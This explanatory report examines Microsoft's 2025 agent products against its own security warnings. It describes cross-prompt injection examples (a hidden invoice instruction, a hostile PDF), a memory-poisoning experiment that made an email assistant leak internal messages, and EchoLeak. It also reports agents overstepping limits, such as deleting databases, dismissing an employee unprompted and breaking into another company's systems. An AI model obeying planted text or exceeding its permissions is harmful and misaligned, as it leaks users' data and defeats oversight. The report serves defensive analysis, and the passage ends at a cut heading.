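# Microsoft's promotion of AI agents and its own warnings about their security

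## What Microsoft promised at Build in May 2025

Microsoft makes the Windows operating system, the Office programs (now Microsoft 365) and the Azure cloud service, and it owns GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. It sells AI assistants across most of these products under the name Copilot. In May 2025, at Build, its annual developer conference, the company announced tools for turning assistants into AI agents and for opening Windows to other firms' agents. Its security staff were already worried about such agents. A month earlier, Microsoft's red team, the employees who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do, had published a list of the ways agents fail.

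### Agents and the access they need

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as opening files, using apps or sending emails, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. If a chatbot gets something wrong, the person reading the answer still decides what to do about it, but an agent may already have sent the email. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the same distinction in his keynote. According to CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025), an edited record of the speech, he explained that assistants give answers and then said, "You can assign tasks to agents and have them execute them." Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, defined an agent on the same stage as something to which a person can delegate a task, and he expected the tasks to grow steadily more complex, according to Roger's Note's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025), a Chinese translation of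 most of the keynote.

One demonstration in that keynote showed how giving an agent access to more services makes it more useful. A presenter asked a travel chatbot where to ski in New Zealand in about eight months. The chatbot got the date wrong (eight months later was January, which is midsummer there). Its answer improved after the presenter connected it to Bing search. The presenter then connected it to a flight-booking service so that it could make the reservation, and mentioned that calendars, hotels and a company's leave-request system could be added next.

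### Cross-prompt injection

Attackers want that access too. Chatbots and agents both use language models, which take in text and predict what text should follow. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that an app joins the developer's instructions and the user's input, both written in ordinary language, and feeds them to the model as a single command. When an agent opens a web page or an email, the contents become part of the same input.

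Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's invoice, and someone has added an instruction to the invoice, in white text on the white page, to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The employee cannot see the instruction, but the model receives it and the employee's request as one run of text and may act on both. This is cross-prompt injection, in which an AI treats text inside a document, web page or screen element as an instruction. Microsoft abbreviates the term to XPIA, and others call it indirect prompt injection. Training makes models better at ignoring such instructions, but nothing in the way they read text guarantees that they will.

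Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to send commands and data separately, which largely solves it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models offer no equivalent separation and that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated". According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the centre advises thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who has none. On that view, the damage depends heavily on how much authority the model has, and Microsoft's announcements at Build were largely about giving agents more authority.

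### The case Microsoft made

Build opened in Seattle on 19 May 2025. Frank Shaw, Microsoft's chief communications officer, wrote the company's official post for the day, *Microsoft Build 2025: The age of AI agents and building the open agentic web*. Its first sentence is "We've entered the era of AI agents." Shaw described an "open agentic web" in which agents make decisions and perform tasks on behalf of people or organisations.

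In his keynote, Nadella compared the agentic web to the Windows programming tools of 1991, the web in 1996, and cloud and mobile computing in 2008, and said the industry was in the "middle innings" of another such shift. He expected every organisation to have people and agents working together. Foley (2025), in *Ten Takeaways from Microsoft Build 2025*, found more than 300 mentions of "agent" in the conference's official news compendium, against around 30 of "Copilot".

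### What each product lets an agent do

The GitHub Copilot coding agent writes and changes software. A programmer assigns it an issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or a request) as they would assign one to a colleague. According to Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, the agent starts a temporary computer in the cloud, copies the project's code onto it, searches for the relevant parts and makes its changes. It submits the changes as a draft pull request, a proposed change for a person to review.

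Nadella said Copilot had gone from "pair programmer to a peer programmer" and would complete bug fixes, new features and maintenance "autonomously". Dohmke made a more limited claim, that the agent was good at "low-to-medium complexity tasks in well-tested codebases". He also listed its default limits. The agent can push code only to branches (working copies of the code) that it created. The person who requested a change cannot approve it. The agent can connect only to a list of trusted internet destinations, and the automated jobs that build and test the software run only after a human approves them. Under those rules, an agent misled by an attacker could propose a harmful change but could not put it into the main code on its own. GitHub launched the agent as a preview for two of its paid plans (GitHub, 2025) and extended it to all paying Copilot subscribers in September (GitHub, *Copilot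 coding agent is now generally available*, 2025).

Copilot Studio lets office staff and developers build agents with little or no code. Microsoft announced that several agents could now share a job. Microsoft's *Multi-agent orchestration, maker controls, and more* (2025) gives the example of one agent pulling sales data from a customer database, a second drafting a proposal in Word and a third scheduling the follow-ups in Outlook. Agents in a limited early-access programme could also operate ordinary apps and websites by clicking buttons and typing into fields.

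The keynote included a working version of the sales example. A presenter had built an agent that answers requests for proposals. When a new request arrived in the inbox, the agent looked up prices and customer records in two business systems, then passed its work to a second agent for a compliance check. This is an attractive use of the technology, but the chain of actions starts automatically when a document arrives from outside the company, which is the kind of opening that cross-prompt injection needs.

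Azure AI Foundry Agent Service does a similar job for professional programmers, and Microsoft runs the underlying infrastructure. Developers can connect agents to more than 1,400 company data sources, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry*, and agents can call one another as tools. The service left preview at Build, but its main features for running several agents together remained in preview. In the Microsoft blog post *Announcing General Availability of Azure AI Foundry Agent Service*, MadsBolaris (2025) suggested using it for customer onboarding and financial transactions, and described groups of agents that respond to changing conditions "with minimal oversight". On the same day, Jared Spataro, who leads workplace AI at the company, promised on Microsoft's Copilot blog that agents would work in teams "with human oversight and direction", so the two posts left it unclear how closely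 customers should supervise their agents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, created by the AI company Anthropic, that agents use to connect to apps, data and tools. Foley repeats the common comparison to a USB-C plug. An MCP server is a small program that provides a capability, such as reading files. An MCP host is the application that uses the capability, such as a code editor, and an MCP client carries the host's requests to the server. Because the format is standard, a developer can build a server once and any compatible agent can use it.

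Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would support MCP natively. DevClass' *MCP will be built into Windows to make an ‘agentic OS’* lists three parts of that support: a registry where agents find the servers on a machine, built-in servers for the file system and other system functions, and a way for apps to offer their own actions to agents. In the keynote, a presenter typed three sentences into a code editor, and an agent installed a version of Linux, set up a website project and restyled the site to match a design in another program, asking for consent along the way. Access for other apps was off by default. Outside developers would get only a private preview, some time after the conference.

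NLWeb extends the idea to websites. This free software lets visitors question a site in everyday language, using data that many sites already publish. Each site that runs it also becomes an MCP server, so agents can query the site too. Microsoft's *Introducing NLWeb* suggests that it could do for the agentic web what HTML, the language of web pages, did for the original web. It names Tripadvisor, Shopify and Eventbrite among the first collaborators. If many sites adopted NLWeb, agents would read much more text that neither their users nor Microsoft had written.

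### What the adoption figures count

Shaw supported the case by citing 15 million developers using GitHub Copilot and more than 230,000 organisations, including 90% of the Fortune 500, that had used Copilot Studio to build "AI agents and automations". These figures count use and don't measure how often an agent finishes a task correctly, or what happens when it doesn't. Nadella said GitHub Copilot "has been used by" more than 15 million developers, which would include people who tried it once and stopped. The coding agent only launched that day, so the 15 million figure doesn't measure its use.

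Spataro's other evidence has the same gap. He cited a Microsoft-sponsored study by the research firm IDC that forecast 1.3 billion agents by 2028. He also said that an agent at the bank Wells Fargo had cut the time staff spend finding a procedure from ten minutes to 30 seconds, but he didn't say how often it found the right one.

Some executives spoke more openly about agents' weaknesses. Scott told reporters that memory was "conspicuously missing" from agents, VentureBeat reported. Ray Smith, the vice president for AI agents, told the same outlet that it was "very hard to create a reliable process that you squeeze into one agent", which he gave as a reason to split the work among several.

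### Security in the launch

Nadella spent part of the keynote on security, and the main new security product was Entra Agent ID. Entra is the system many companies use to control who can sign in to what. Agent ID gives every agent built in Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry its own entry in the company's Entra directory, which Microsoft (2025) likened to stamping an identification number on a new car before it leaves the factory. Without such a record, a company may not know how many agents it has. Microsoft had this problem itself. Alex Simons, the vice president in charge of Entra, said the company was running 27,000 agents internally and had added 5,000 in the previous few weeks, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Microsoft Entra Agent ID* (2025).

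The first version of Agent ID did less than some of the marketing implied. Microsoft's Foundry announcement said Agent ID provided "full visibility and control" over what agents can do, then explained that several of the controls would come "soon". *Announcing Microsoft Entra Agent ID* (Simons, 2025) said more plainly that the preview offered a list of agents and that customers would need more than that. Simons promised more features in the following months, including least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access a task needs. Two readers commented under his post that their new Foundry agents weren't appearing in the list as described.

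An identity also does little to stop cross-prompt injection, because a hijacked agent signs in as itself and uses its own permissions. Least privilege would at least reduce those permissions. To counter the injection itself, Microsoft added a feature named Spotlighting to the Foundry filter that looks for malicious instructions in incoming data, but it gave no detection rate in its announcement.

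The most candid document of the day was a companion post to Shaw's, Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), which set out the plan of David Weston, a corporate vice president, for MCP on Windows. It explains why agents raise the stakes. In a simple chat app, a successful injection might make the model break its rules or leak what it has stored. With MCP, the result could be "full remote code execution", meaning that an attacker runs programs of their choosing on the victim's computer. The post names eight risks:

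- Cross-prompt injection, where malicious content in a document or on the screen overrides the agent's instructions.
- Authentication gaps, since MCP's methods for checking who is connecting were new and developers applied them inconsistently.
- Credential leakage, if an agent runs with all of the user's privileges and exposes passwords or access tokens.
- Tool poisoning, where an unvetted or low-quality server offers an agent something dangerous.
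- Lack of containment, so that one compromised agent affects the whole session or system.
- Limited security review, because developers were writing many servers in a hurry.
- Supply-chain risks, if a public registry of servers spreads malware.
- Command injection, where a server fails to check its input and runs an attacker's commands.

Microsoft gave "data exfiltration or malware installation" as examples of what the first of these could lead to. Data exfiltration is the unauthorised sending of private data to an outsider. Microsoft published this warning on launch day, five months before it warned Windows users about both dangers in connection with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in a user's apps.

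Weston's plan had four main controls. All MCP traffic would pass through a Windows component that enforces policy and keeps a record. Users would approve each tool separately for each application. Windows would list a server in its MCP registry only if the server met a security baseline, which required its maker to sign the code, declare the privileges it needs and leave its tools unchanged while it runs. Where possible, Windows would isolate servers from one another and from the rest of the system.

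These measures address most of the listed threats fairly well. Signed code and fixed tools make poisoning harder, and isolation limits how far a compromised server can reach. The measures do less against cross-prompt injection. If a user has approved a file tool for legitimate work, a hijacked agent can use it too, and none of the four controls changes how the model interprets a hidden line in an invoice. Microsoft planned to add defences against this, such as isolating prompts and having a second model check the first. It also cautioned that some protections might not be enforced during the developer preview, but said it would switch them on before the general release.

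## The Red Team's list of ways agents fail, April 2025

Microsoft's AI Red Team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, on 24 April 2025, less than four weeks before Build. The paper describes 27 failure modes, or distinct ways a system can go wrong, only some of which need an attacker. The researchers also ran an experiment in which a single email got an AI assistant to leak a company's internal messages.

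### How the team compiled the list

The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. This is harder with agents than with a pump or a radio because people don't agree on what an agent is. Bryan and colleagues started from the World Economic Forum's definition, "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals". They then looked for failures in five abilities that most agents have at least some of: acting autonomously, observing their surroundings, changing them, remembering, and working with other agents.

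Microsoft described three sources for the list when it announced the paper. The Red Team catalogued failures from its own attacks on Microsoft's agents. Groups across the company, including Microsoft Research, the Security Response Center, the Office of Responsible AI and several teams that build agents, then checked and refined the entries. Finally, the team interviewed outside developers. The paper puts the interviews first and gives them a larger role, as a way to learn what people were building and planned to build.

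The team had already attacked more than 100 of Microsoft's AI products, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), published that January, describes this work. But Bryan and colleagues don't report how many developers they interviewed, which agents they attacked, or which of the 27 entries came from tests and which from discussion.

### The grid of 27 entries

The Red Team classified the failures as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing ones. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example when an attacker reads private data or changes what an agent is trying to do. A safety failure harms users or society, often with no attacker involved. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing ones also occur in other generative AI systems but are more likely or more damaging in agents.

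| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6 entries: agent compromise; agent injection (adding rogue agents); agent impersonation; tampering with how new agents are set up; manipulation of the order in which agents work; jailbreaks assembled across several agents | 4 entries: harmful content in messages between agents; unfair treatment of some users; loss of organisational knowledge; putting the goal ahead of safety |
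| Existing | 10 entries: memory poisoning and theft; poisoning of reference documents; cross-prompt injection; bypass of human approval; compromised or malicious tools; incorrect permissions; resource exhaustion; insufficient isolation; excessive agency; losing track of where data came from | 7 entries: insufficient transparency and accountability; unhealthy attachment to an agent; bias amplification; agents posing as people; consent requests that users can't properly understand; hallucinations; misinterpretation of instructions |

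The Red Team expects all six novel security failures mainly in systems with several agents, which Microsoft promoted heavily at Build. In its example of impersonation, an attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one, and work meant for the real agent goes to the impostor. In another example, the attacker adds ten agents to a group that decides by consensus and tells them all to vote the same way. Both attackers must already be able to add agents to the system, which is a fairly demanding requirement.

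Cross-prompt injection requires much less of the attacker, who only has to get some text in front of the agent. The Red Team calls it "potentially the most significant failure mode" for agents, because they take in so much outside data and a successful injection can lead to other failures on the list. The list classifies it as existing rather than novel, since chatbots that read web pages already had the problem.

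*AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (Lemos, 2025) led with the ten new classes of failure. But when Lemos asked Pete Bryan, who led the work, which problems were more immediate, Bryan named four, and only agent compromise is among the new classes. The other three were indirect prompt injection, human-in-the-loop bypass and memory poisoning.

### Failures without an attacker

In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that manages a database has the goal of adding new entries. When storage runs low, it deletes all the existing entries to make room. Nobody has attacked it or given it a bad instruction. It is pursuing its goal without having been told that the old records matter more than the new ones. The paper lists this under putting the goal ahead of safety, along with a laboratory agent that goes ahead with an experiment producing a harmful compound while people are in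 the room.

A similar failure happened within three months, in July 2025, when a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes. The database held the live data for the founder's service. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this among 695 documented incidents. Microsoft's scenario depended on a shortage of storage, so the Replit case doesn't confirm its details, but it does show that an agent with write access to a database can destroy it without an attacker's help.

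Two other scenarios involve ordinary office requests. A user who is discussing one record in a database tells an agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. A manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, dismisses the employee without consulting anyone. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) traces both failures to agents' default of going ahead when they are uncertain. Applying least privilege by letting the agent only read personnel records would prevent the dismissal, though it would not improve the model's judgement.

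Two entries describe how user approval can fail as a safeguard. In one, an agent about to email a sensitive document to several addresses asks the user for permission to send an email, but doesn't say who will receive it or what it contains, so the user approves. In the other, an attacker makes the agent repeat an action many times, which sends the user so many approval requests that they stop reading them and approve the one the attacker wanted. A month later, David Weston made user approval one of the four main controls in his plan for MCP on Windows. These scenarios suggest that it works only if the requests are informative and fairly rare.

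### Predictions and observed failures

The scenarios are illustrations, and the list rests largely on expert judgement. It has no frequencies, so a reader can't tell whether misread instructions are more common than impostor agents. Bryan and colleagues say that the list isn't exhaustive and that not every entry will apply to every agent. They left out weaknesses that agents inherit from their language models, unless acting as an agent adds to the problem.

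Wang and colleagues criticise Microsoft's approach as "anticipating failures rather than observing them". They instead started from incidents in two public databases and grouped them into 12 failure modes. Their criticism is fair for much of the list, although it overlooks the Red Team's tests of Microsoft's own agents. In *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), Microsoft similarly called the first version "largely forward-looking" and said that a further year of testing had confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others.

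Incident databases have the opposite weakness, because they contain only failures that somebody noticed and reported. A deleted database is hard to miss, but an agent that quietly sends copies of emails to a stranger may never be reported. To find attacks of that sort, a security team has to work out what could happen and then try it.

### The memory-poisoning experiment

The Red Team's list includes memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false facts or instructions in an agent's memory so that the agent acts on them later. An ordinary prompt injection stops working once the malicious text leaves the model's context, but a poisoned memory can affect the agent's work long after the message that planted it.

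Giorgio Severi led the experiment. The team built an email assistant on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The assistant could reply to an email, ignore it or notify its owner. It also had a store of written notes about past work, with tools for searching the notes and adding to them. It decided when to use these tools, and nobody had to approve new notes.

The planted email arrived first. It looked like a routine work message but contained an instruction to forward correspondence about the company's internal code to an outside address. The team then sent 30 test emails, ten for each of the assistant's three possible actions. The ten that called for a reply were all about internal code, so each gave the attack a chance to work.

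For the attack to succeed, the assistant had to save the instruction as a note when it processed the planted email. When a colleague later asked about the code, it had to search its notes, find the instruction and follow it. This happened in four of the ten cases. In the other six, the assistant replied without searching its notes.

The team then changed the assistant's standing instructions, telling it to search its memory before responding to any email and to save new information relevant to its owner's work. After this change, the assistant forwarded the messages more than 80% of the time.

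A sensible developer might make this change. An assistant that ignores its notes will forget what its owner has told it, and Kevin Scott complained at Build that agents had too little memory. But the assistant had been accidentally protected by not always searching its notes. A search returns planted notes along with genuine ones, and the assistant had no check on where a note came from or whether it made sense. Once it searched every time, it found the attacker's instruction whenever there was a relevant email, and usually followed it.

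*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. The researchers ran the same language model in two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and tried to plant instructions in the memory of each. Hermes, which saves notes more readily, stored 67% of the planted instructions, and OpenClaw stored 34%. Hermes also loads its notes into every new session automatically, whereas OpenClaw has to search for them. Once an instruction was in memory, Hermes acted on it in a later session 65% of the time and OpenClaw 17%. Since the model was the same, the difference came from how the systems handled memory.

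The email experiment had only ten cases, so the 95% confidence interval around the 40% result runs from about 17% to 69%. The paper doesn't give the count behind "over 80%". If it was nine out of ten, the interval would run from about 60% to 98%, which overlaps with the first. The explanation is better supported than the exact rates, because the Red Team could see that the assistant had skipped its notes in the cases where the attack failed.

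The team also found that the attack could be hard to notice. At first the assistant often revealed it by mentioning the forwarding in its reply. After the team reworded the planted instruction, the assistant replied normally and forwarded the conversation separately. It still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but a newer one shares its weakness. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of poisoned memory with no defences in place. GPT-4o followed the poisoned memory in 55% of cases, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, did so in 67%. These rates can't be compared with the email results because the tasks differ, and models newer than GPT-5 have since appeared. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a more capable model will recognise a planted note. Outside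 the laboratory, Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies trying to plant recommendations for themselves in AI assistants' memories, mostly through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites.

### The controls and what they cost

Bryan and colleagues recommend controls in six general areas:

- Identity: give each agent its own identifier, so that a company can set its permissions separately and trace which agent did what.
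- Memory: limit which parts of a system can read or write each kind of memory, and let users see and correct what an agent has stored.
- Control flow: use fixed rules, which the model can't override, to decide which checks must run and which tools and data the agent can use at a given point.
- Isolation: keep the agent away from files, systems and parts of the screen that its job doesn't involve.
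- Interface design: show users enough about a proposed action for their consent to mean something.
- Logging: record what agents do, so that people can spot failures in time and investigate them afterwards.

For cross-prompt injection, they also recommend placing less trust in outside data and using techniques that help a model distinguish data from instructions. Those techniques can only reduce the risk, so it matters that most of the six general controls limit the damage after an injection succeeds. In the email experiment, a fixed rule against forwarding internal messages to unknown addresses would have stopped the leak, whatever was in the assistant's notes.

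To protect the assistant's memory, the authors propose that someone or something outside the assistant should validate every new note, and that the system should check notes for relevance and accuracy before acting on them. An automatic check is difficult to build. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection filters on memory-poisoning attacks, and the best caught 68%. It caught only about 43% of the attacks that contained no explicit command, such as a false statement about company procedure in an otherwise normal document. A person might do better, but would have to review every note and might start approving them without reading carefully, as in the paper's scenario about approval requests.

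The Red Team accepts that such controls have drawbacks. It calls autonomy "a key value" of agents and writes that developers will have to balance control over an agent's tools and data against the benefits of unrestricted access. It doesn't specify the right balance, since that depends on what the agent is for. Bryan told Lemos that developers should settle these questions early, when designing the system, and should not fully trust a model's output.

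Of Microsoft's products at Build, GitHub's coding agent worked under tight limits, while Microsoft promoted Azure AI Foundry Agent Service partly on how little oversight its agents would need.

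## The Windows warning and the safeguards behind it, June to December 2025

About three weeks after Build, a security company disclosed that a single email could have made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a customer's private data. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. In October it warned that the same kind of attack could lead an agent on Windows to leak files or install malware.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the emails and files that an employee can open. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee and get Copilot to send some of this material outside the company. They called the flaw EchoLeak. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, only to use Copilot as usual afterwards. The attacker could reach only what that employee could see, but as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows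 risk of AI agents* points out, this might well include sensitive content.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the discovery of the flaw to January 2025, when Aim reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and it became public on 11 June. The company therefore knew about the flaw when it presented its agents at Build.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), according to the record at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both judged the attack easy to carry out and the loss of confidentiality serious. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because it judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot.

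There is no evidence that any customer was a victim. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded its exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data exfiltration in an AI product in commercial use, but it was researchers who made it work.

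It was still a bad sign for agents. The email got past Microsoft's filter for cross-prompt injection and further safeguards meant to stop data from leaving. Copilot couldn't even send emails on its own, and the agent Microsoft announced four months later could do much more.

### The warning and its dates

On 16 October 2025 Microsoft announced a version of Copilot Actions, its experimental agent that clicks and types, for working with files on a user's PC. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), published that day, suggested using it to update documents, organise files, book tickets or send emails. Microsoft also warned of cross-prompt injection "leading to unintended actions like data exfiltration or malware installation", the same two dangers it had named in its May post about MCP.

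Microsoft also put the warning on a support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), but most of the press coverage came a month later. On 17 November the company updated the page and began releasing Copilot Actions to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows. The release was gradual and excluded the European Economic Area. In *Copilot on Windows* (2025), Microsoft told testers that the agent could sort holiday photos, organise a Downloads folder or extract information from a PDF. It added that the agent might make mistakes and that they should monitor it closely.

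Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* treated the support page as new. TechRadar's *I get why some people are suddenly freaking out about AI agents* correctly traced the page to October and identified Microsoft's November addition, a recommendation that users "understand the security implications of enabling an agent on your computer".

Microsoft was warning about something that could happen. It didn't report any attack on Copilot Actions, which hardly anyone could use before mid-November. Some of the headlines could have left readers thinking that one had taken place.

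### One hostile PDF

Suppose Maria has 200 PDFs in her Downloads folder and asks Copilot Actions to sort them by supplier. One PDF, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions for the agent to find her tax returns in the Documents folder, upload them to a website and install a program. (PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* explained the warning with a similar example.) Suppose the agent follows these instructions.

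The Windows setting that allows such agents is off by default, which protects users as long as it stays off. Only an administrator of the PC can turn it on, but it then applies to everyone who uses the machine, so one person may make this decision for a whole family.

Agents that integrate with Windows must also carry a digital signature from a trusted source, so that Microsoft can revoke a malicious agent's signature and Windows can block it. This would help Maria if she had downloaded a fake agent, but hers is genuine, and its signature remains valid while it follows the stranger's instructions.

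The agent runs under its own account without administrator rights, so it should be unable to make system-wide changes or open the parts of Maria's profile where her apps keep their data. These limits would also restrict the stranger's program, although a program running under the agent's account could presumably reach any file the agent could. The separate account would also help an investigator tell the agent's actions from Maria's, but it wouldn't recover the tax returns.

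The agent workspace is a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where the agent works while Maria uses the PC. It limits what the agent can see of her desktop, such as a bank statement she has open. Microsoft says the workspace is more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine, which simulates a second computer. Microsoft has also committed to treating the workspace as a security boundary, so it should fix any flaw that lets an agent break out. But the stranger doesn't need the agent to break out, because it can open the Documents folder from inside the workspace and use web applications, which give it a possible way to send the files.

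Approval is the safeguard most likely to stop the upload. If the agent asked Maria whether it could send her tax returns to a website she had never heard of, she would refuse. But Microsoft said only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps. It didn't explain whether fixed rules or the model would decide which steps were sensitive, and a hijacked model can't be relied on to decide that. The request would also have to name the files and the website, since the Red Team had described in April how users approve vague requests.

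Maria can watch the agent's progress and take over at any time. However, Microsoft promotes the workspace as a way to get tasks done while the user does something else, so she may not be watching.

### Access to personal folders

In its October post, Microsoft promised that an agent "will only obtain access to resources you explicitly provide permission to". In the first version of the feature, however, once an administrator had turned on the setting, Windows gave agents read and write access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders whenever they needed it. To restrict this access, the user had to turn the whole setting off.

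Maria's agent needed only her Downloads folder, but it could also open the tax returns in Documents. It had write access to the folders, so an attacker who hijacked it could have changed or deleted her files.

Microsoft could reasonably argue that an administrator who read the support page gave explicit permission by turning on the setting, since the page disclosed the folder access, but that argument is weak for everyone else who uses the PC. The arrangement also fell short of the principle of least privilege on the same page, where Microsoft wrote that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Copilot Actions already let users attach a particular file or folder to a request, which would have been a natural way to set the limits.

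On 18 November, Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) repeated the promise of explicit permission and, a few paragraphs later, repeated that agents had default access to personal folders. Microsoft did offer businesses more control, letting their IT staff turn off the workspace across the company and follow agents' actions in the event logs. MCP servers had to meet the signing and declaration rules that David Weston had planned in May, though developers could relax these checks for testing.

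On 5 December, Microsoft added preview build 26100.7344 to the support page. This build introduced consent for each agent. By default, Windows asked the user when an agent wanted files in the six folders, and the user could always allow that agent, be asked every time, or refuse it altogether. This was much closer to the promise, but the choice covered the six folders as a group. If Maria agreed so that an agent could sort her downloads, she could still expose her tax returns.

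### Why Microsoft plans for attacks that succeed

Most of these safeguards limit what a hijacked agent can do rather than prevent the hijacking. Microsoft's Security Response Center, which handles reports of vulnerabilities, had explained this choice in July in an account of the company's defences (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Because nobody has found a deterministic way to detect every injection, Microsoft tries to design its products so that an injection can succeed without harming the customer. It likewise advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable.

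Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but a person has to send it, so a hidden instruction can corrupt the draft but can't send it. Microsoft admits that such approval steps make a product less convenient. They are also harder to keep in an agent meant to finish the job by itself.

The company still tries to prevent injections. One of its methods, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. In the version called datamarking, software puts a special character between all the words of a document, and the developer tells the model never to obey text marked this way. Another version encodes the whole document in a form the model can decode.

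*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 1,000 documents with planted instructions. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at ordinary tasks, but the more capable GPT-4 performed well with it.

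These are good results against an easy attack. Every planted instruction told the model, with some variation, to reply with a single keyword, and nobody adapted the attacks to get around the marking. Hines and colleagues write that spotlighting isn't perfectly secure. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers tried a version of spotlighting on emails. They concluded that it worked mainly by disrupting the way the model splits a planted instruction into pieces, and expected it to do poorly against attacks in some languages.

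FIDES, a Microsoft research system, relies on fixed rules instead. It labels each piece of data by whether it is trustworthy and who may see it. Once an agent has read something untrusted, the rules block it from taking consequential actions, such as sending a message to an outsider.

This alone would stop a lot of legitimate work, so FIDES can hide untrusted text from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. In Maria's case, the second model could pick each PDF's supplier from a fixed list, and the hidden instruction would never reach the main model.

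*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) compared FIDES with a basic agent, both using GPT-4o, on 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. The completion rates below are averages across the four settings, with no attack under way.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 152 | 84% |
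| Basic agent, with rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 50% |

The rules stopped every attack, with or without FIDES. FIDES recovered some of the work that the rules would otherwise have blocked. Even so, the protected agent completed 50% of its tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected one, which is a large loss for a product that Microsoft sells on its usefulness. A stronger model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

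Some of the failures were intentional. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants. The rules don't keep answers accurate either, so a hostile email could still distort a summary. The researchers knew which data the test attacks would target and labelled it as untrusted, an advantage a real company wouldn't have.

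Microsoft said in July that it would base its next generation of defences on FIDES and similar research. Its October post about Copilot Actions didn't mention FIDES or spotlighting.

### Who carries the risk

Critics objected to the warning as well as to the agent. TechRadar asked whether the sentence added in November was "some sort of get-out clause" that left users to study the documents and weigh the risks on their own. Windows Latest, a news site, asked why Microsoft was using Windows 11 as a test bed if agents were risky enough to need separate accounts and isolated sessions. It also brought up Recall, a Windows feature that saved frequent screenshots of users' activity. Microsoft had delayed Recall and made it optional after a privacy backlash.

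Microsoft said on its own pages that Copilot Actions was an optional, experimental preview and that it would add more security controls before a general release. Both critics gave Microsoft some credit. Windows Latest thought the design looked smart on paper, and TechRadar accepted that anyone who tries experimental software takes a risk.

This defence is fair where testers are concerned, but it would be stronger if the warning had told them more. Microsoft told users to understand the security implications but published no figures on how often Copilot Actions obeyed hidden instructions in its own tests, so even a careful reader couldn't tell whether the danger was rare or common. The defence also depends on the feature staying optional. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's new agentic AI features introduce new security risks* noted that Microsoft wasn't forcing it on users "(yet)", and TechRadar's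 main worry was whether the company would close the gaps before agents reached the finished version of Windows.

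## How testing and events in 2026 widened the warnings

In October 2025, Microsoft warned Windows users about possible attacks. Over the following months, its Red Team reported carrying out such attacks on agents already in use, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without an attacker directing them. By the autumn of 2026, Microsoft was telling customers not to trust the models themselves, while promoting Copilot as the centre of office work.

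### Version 2.0 of the Red Team's list

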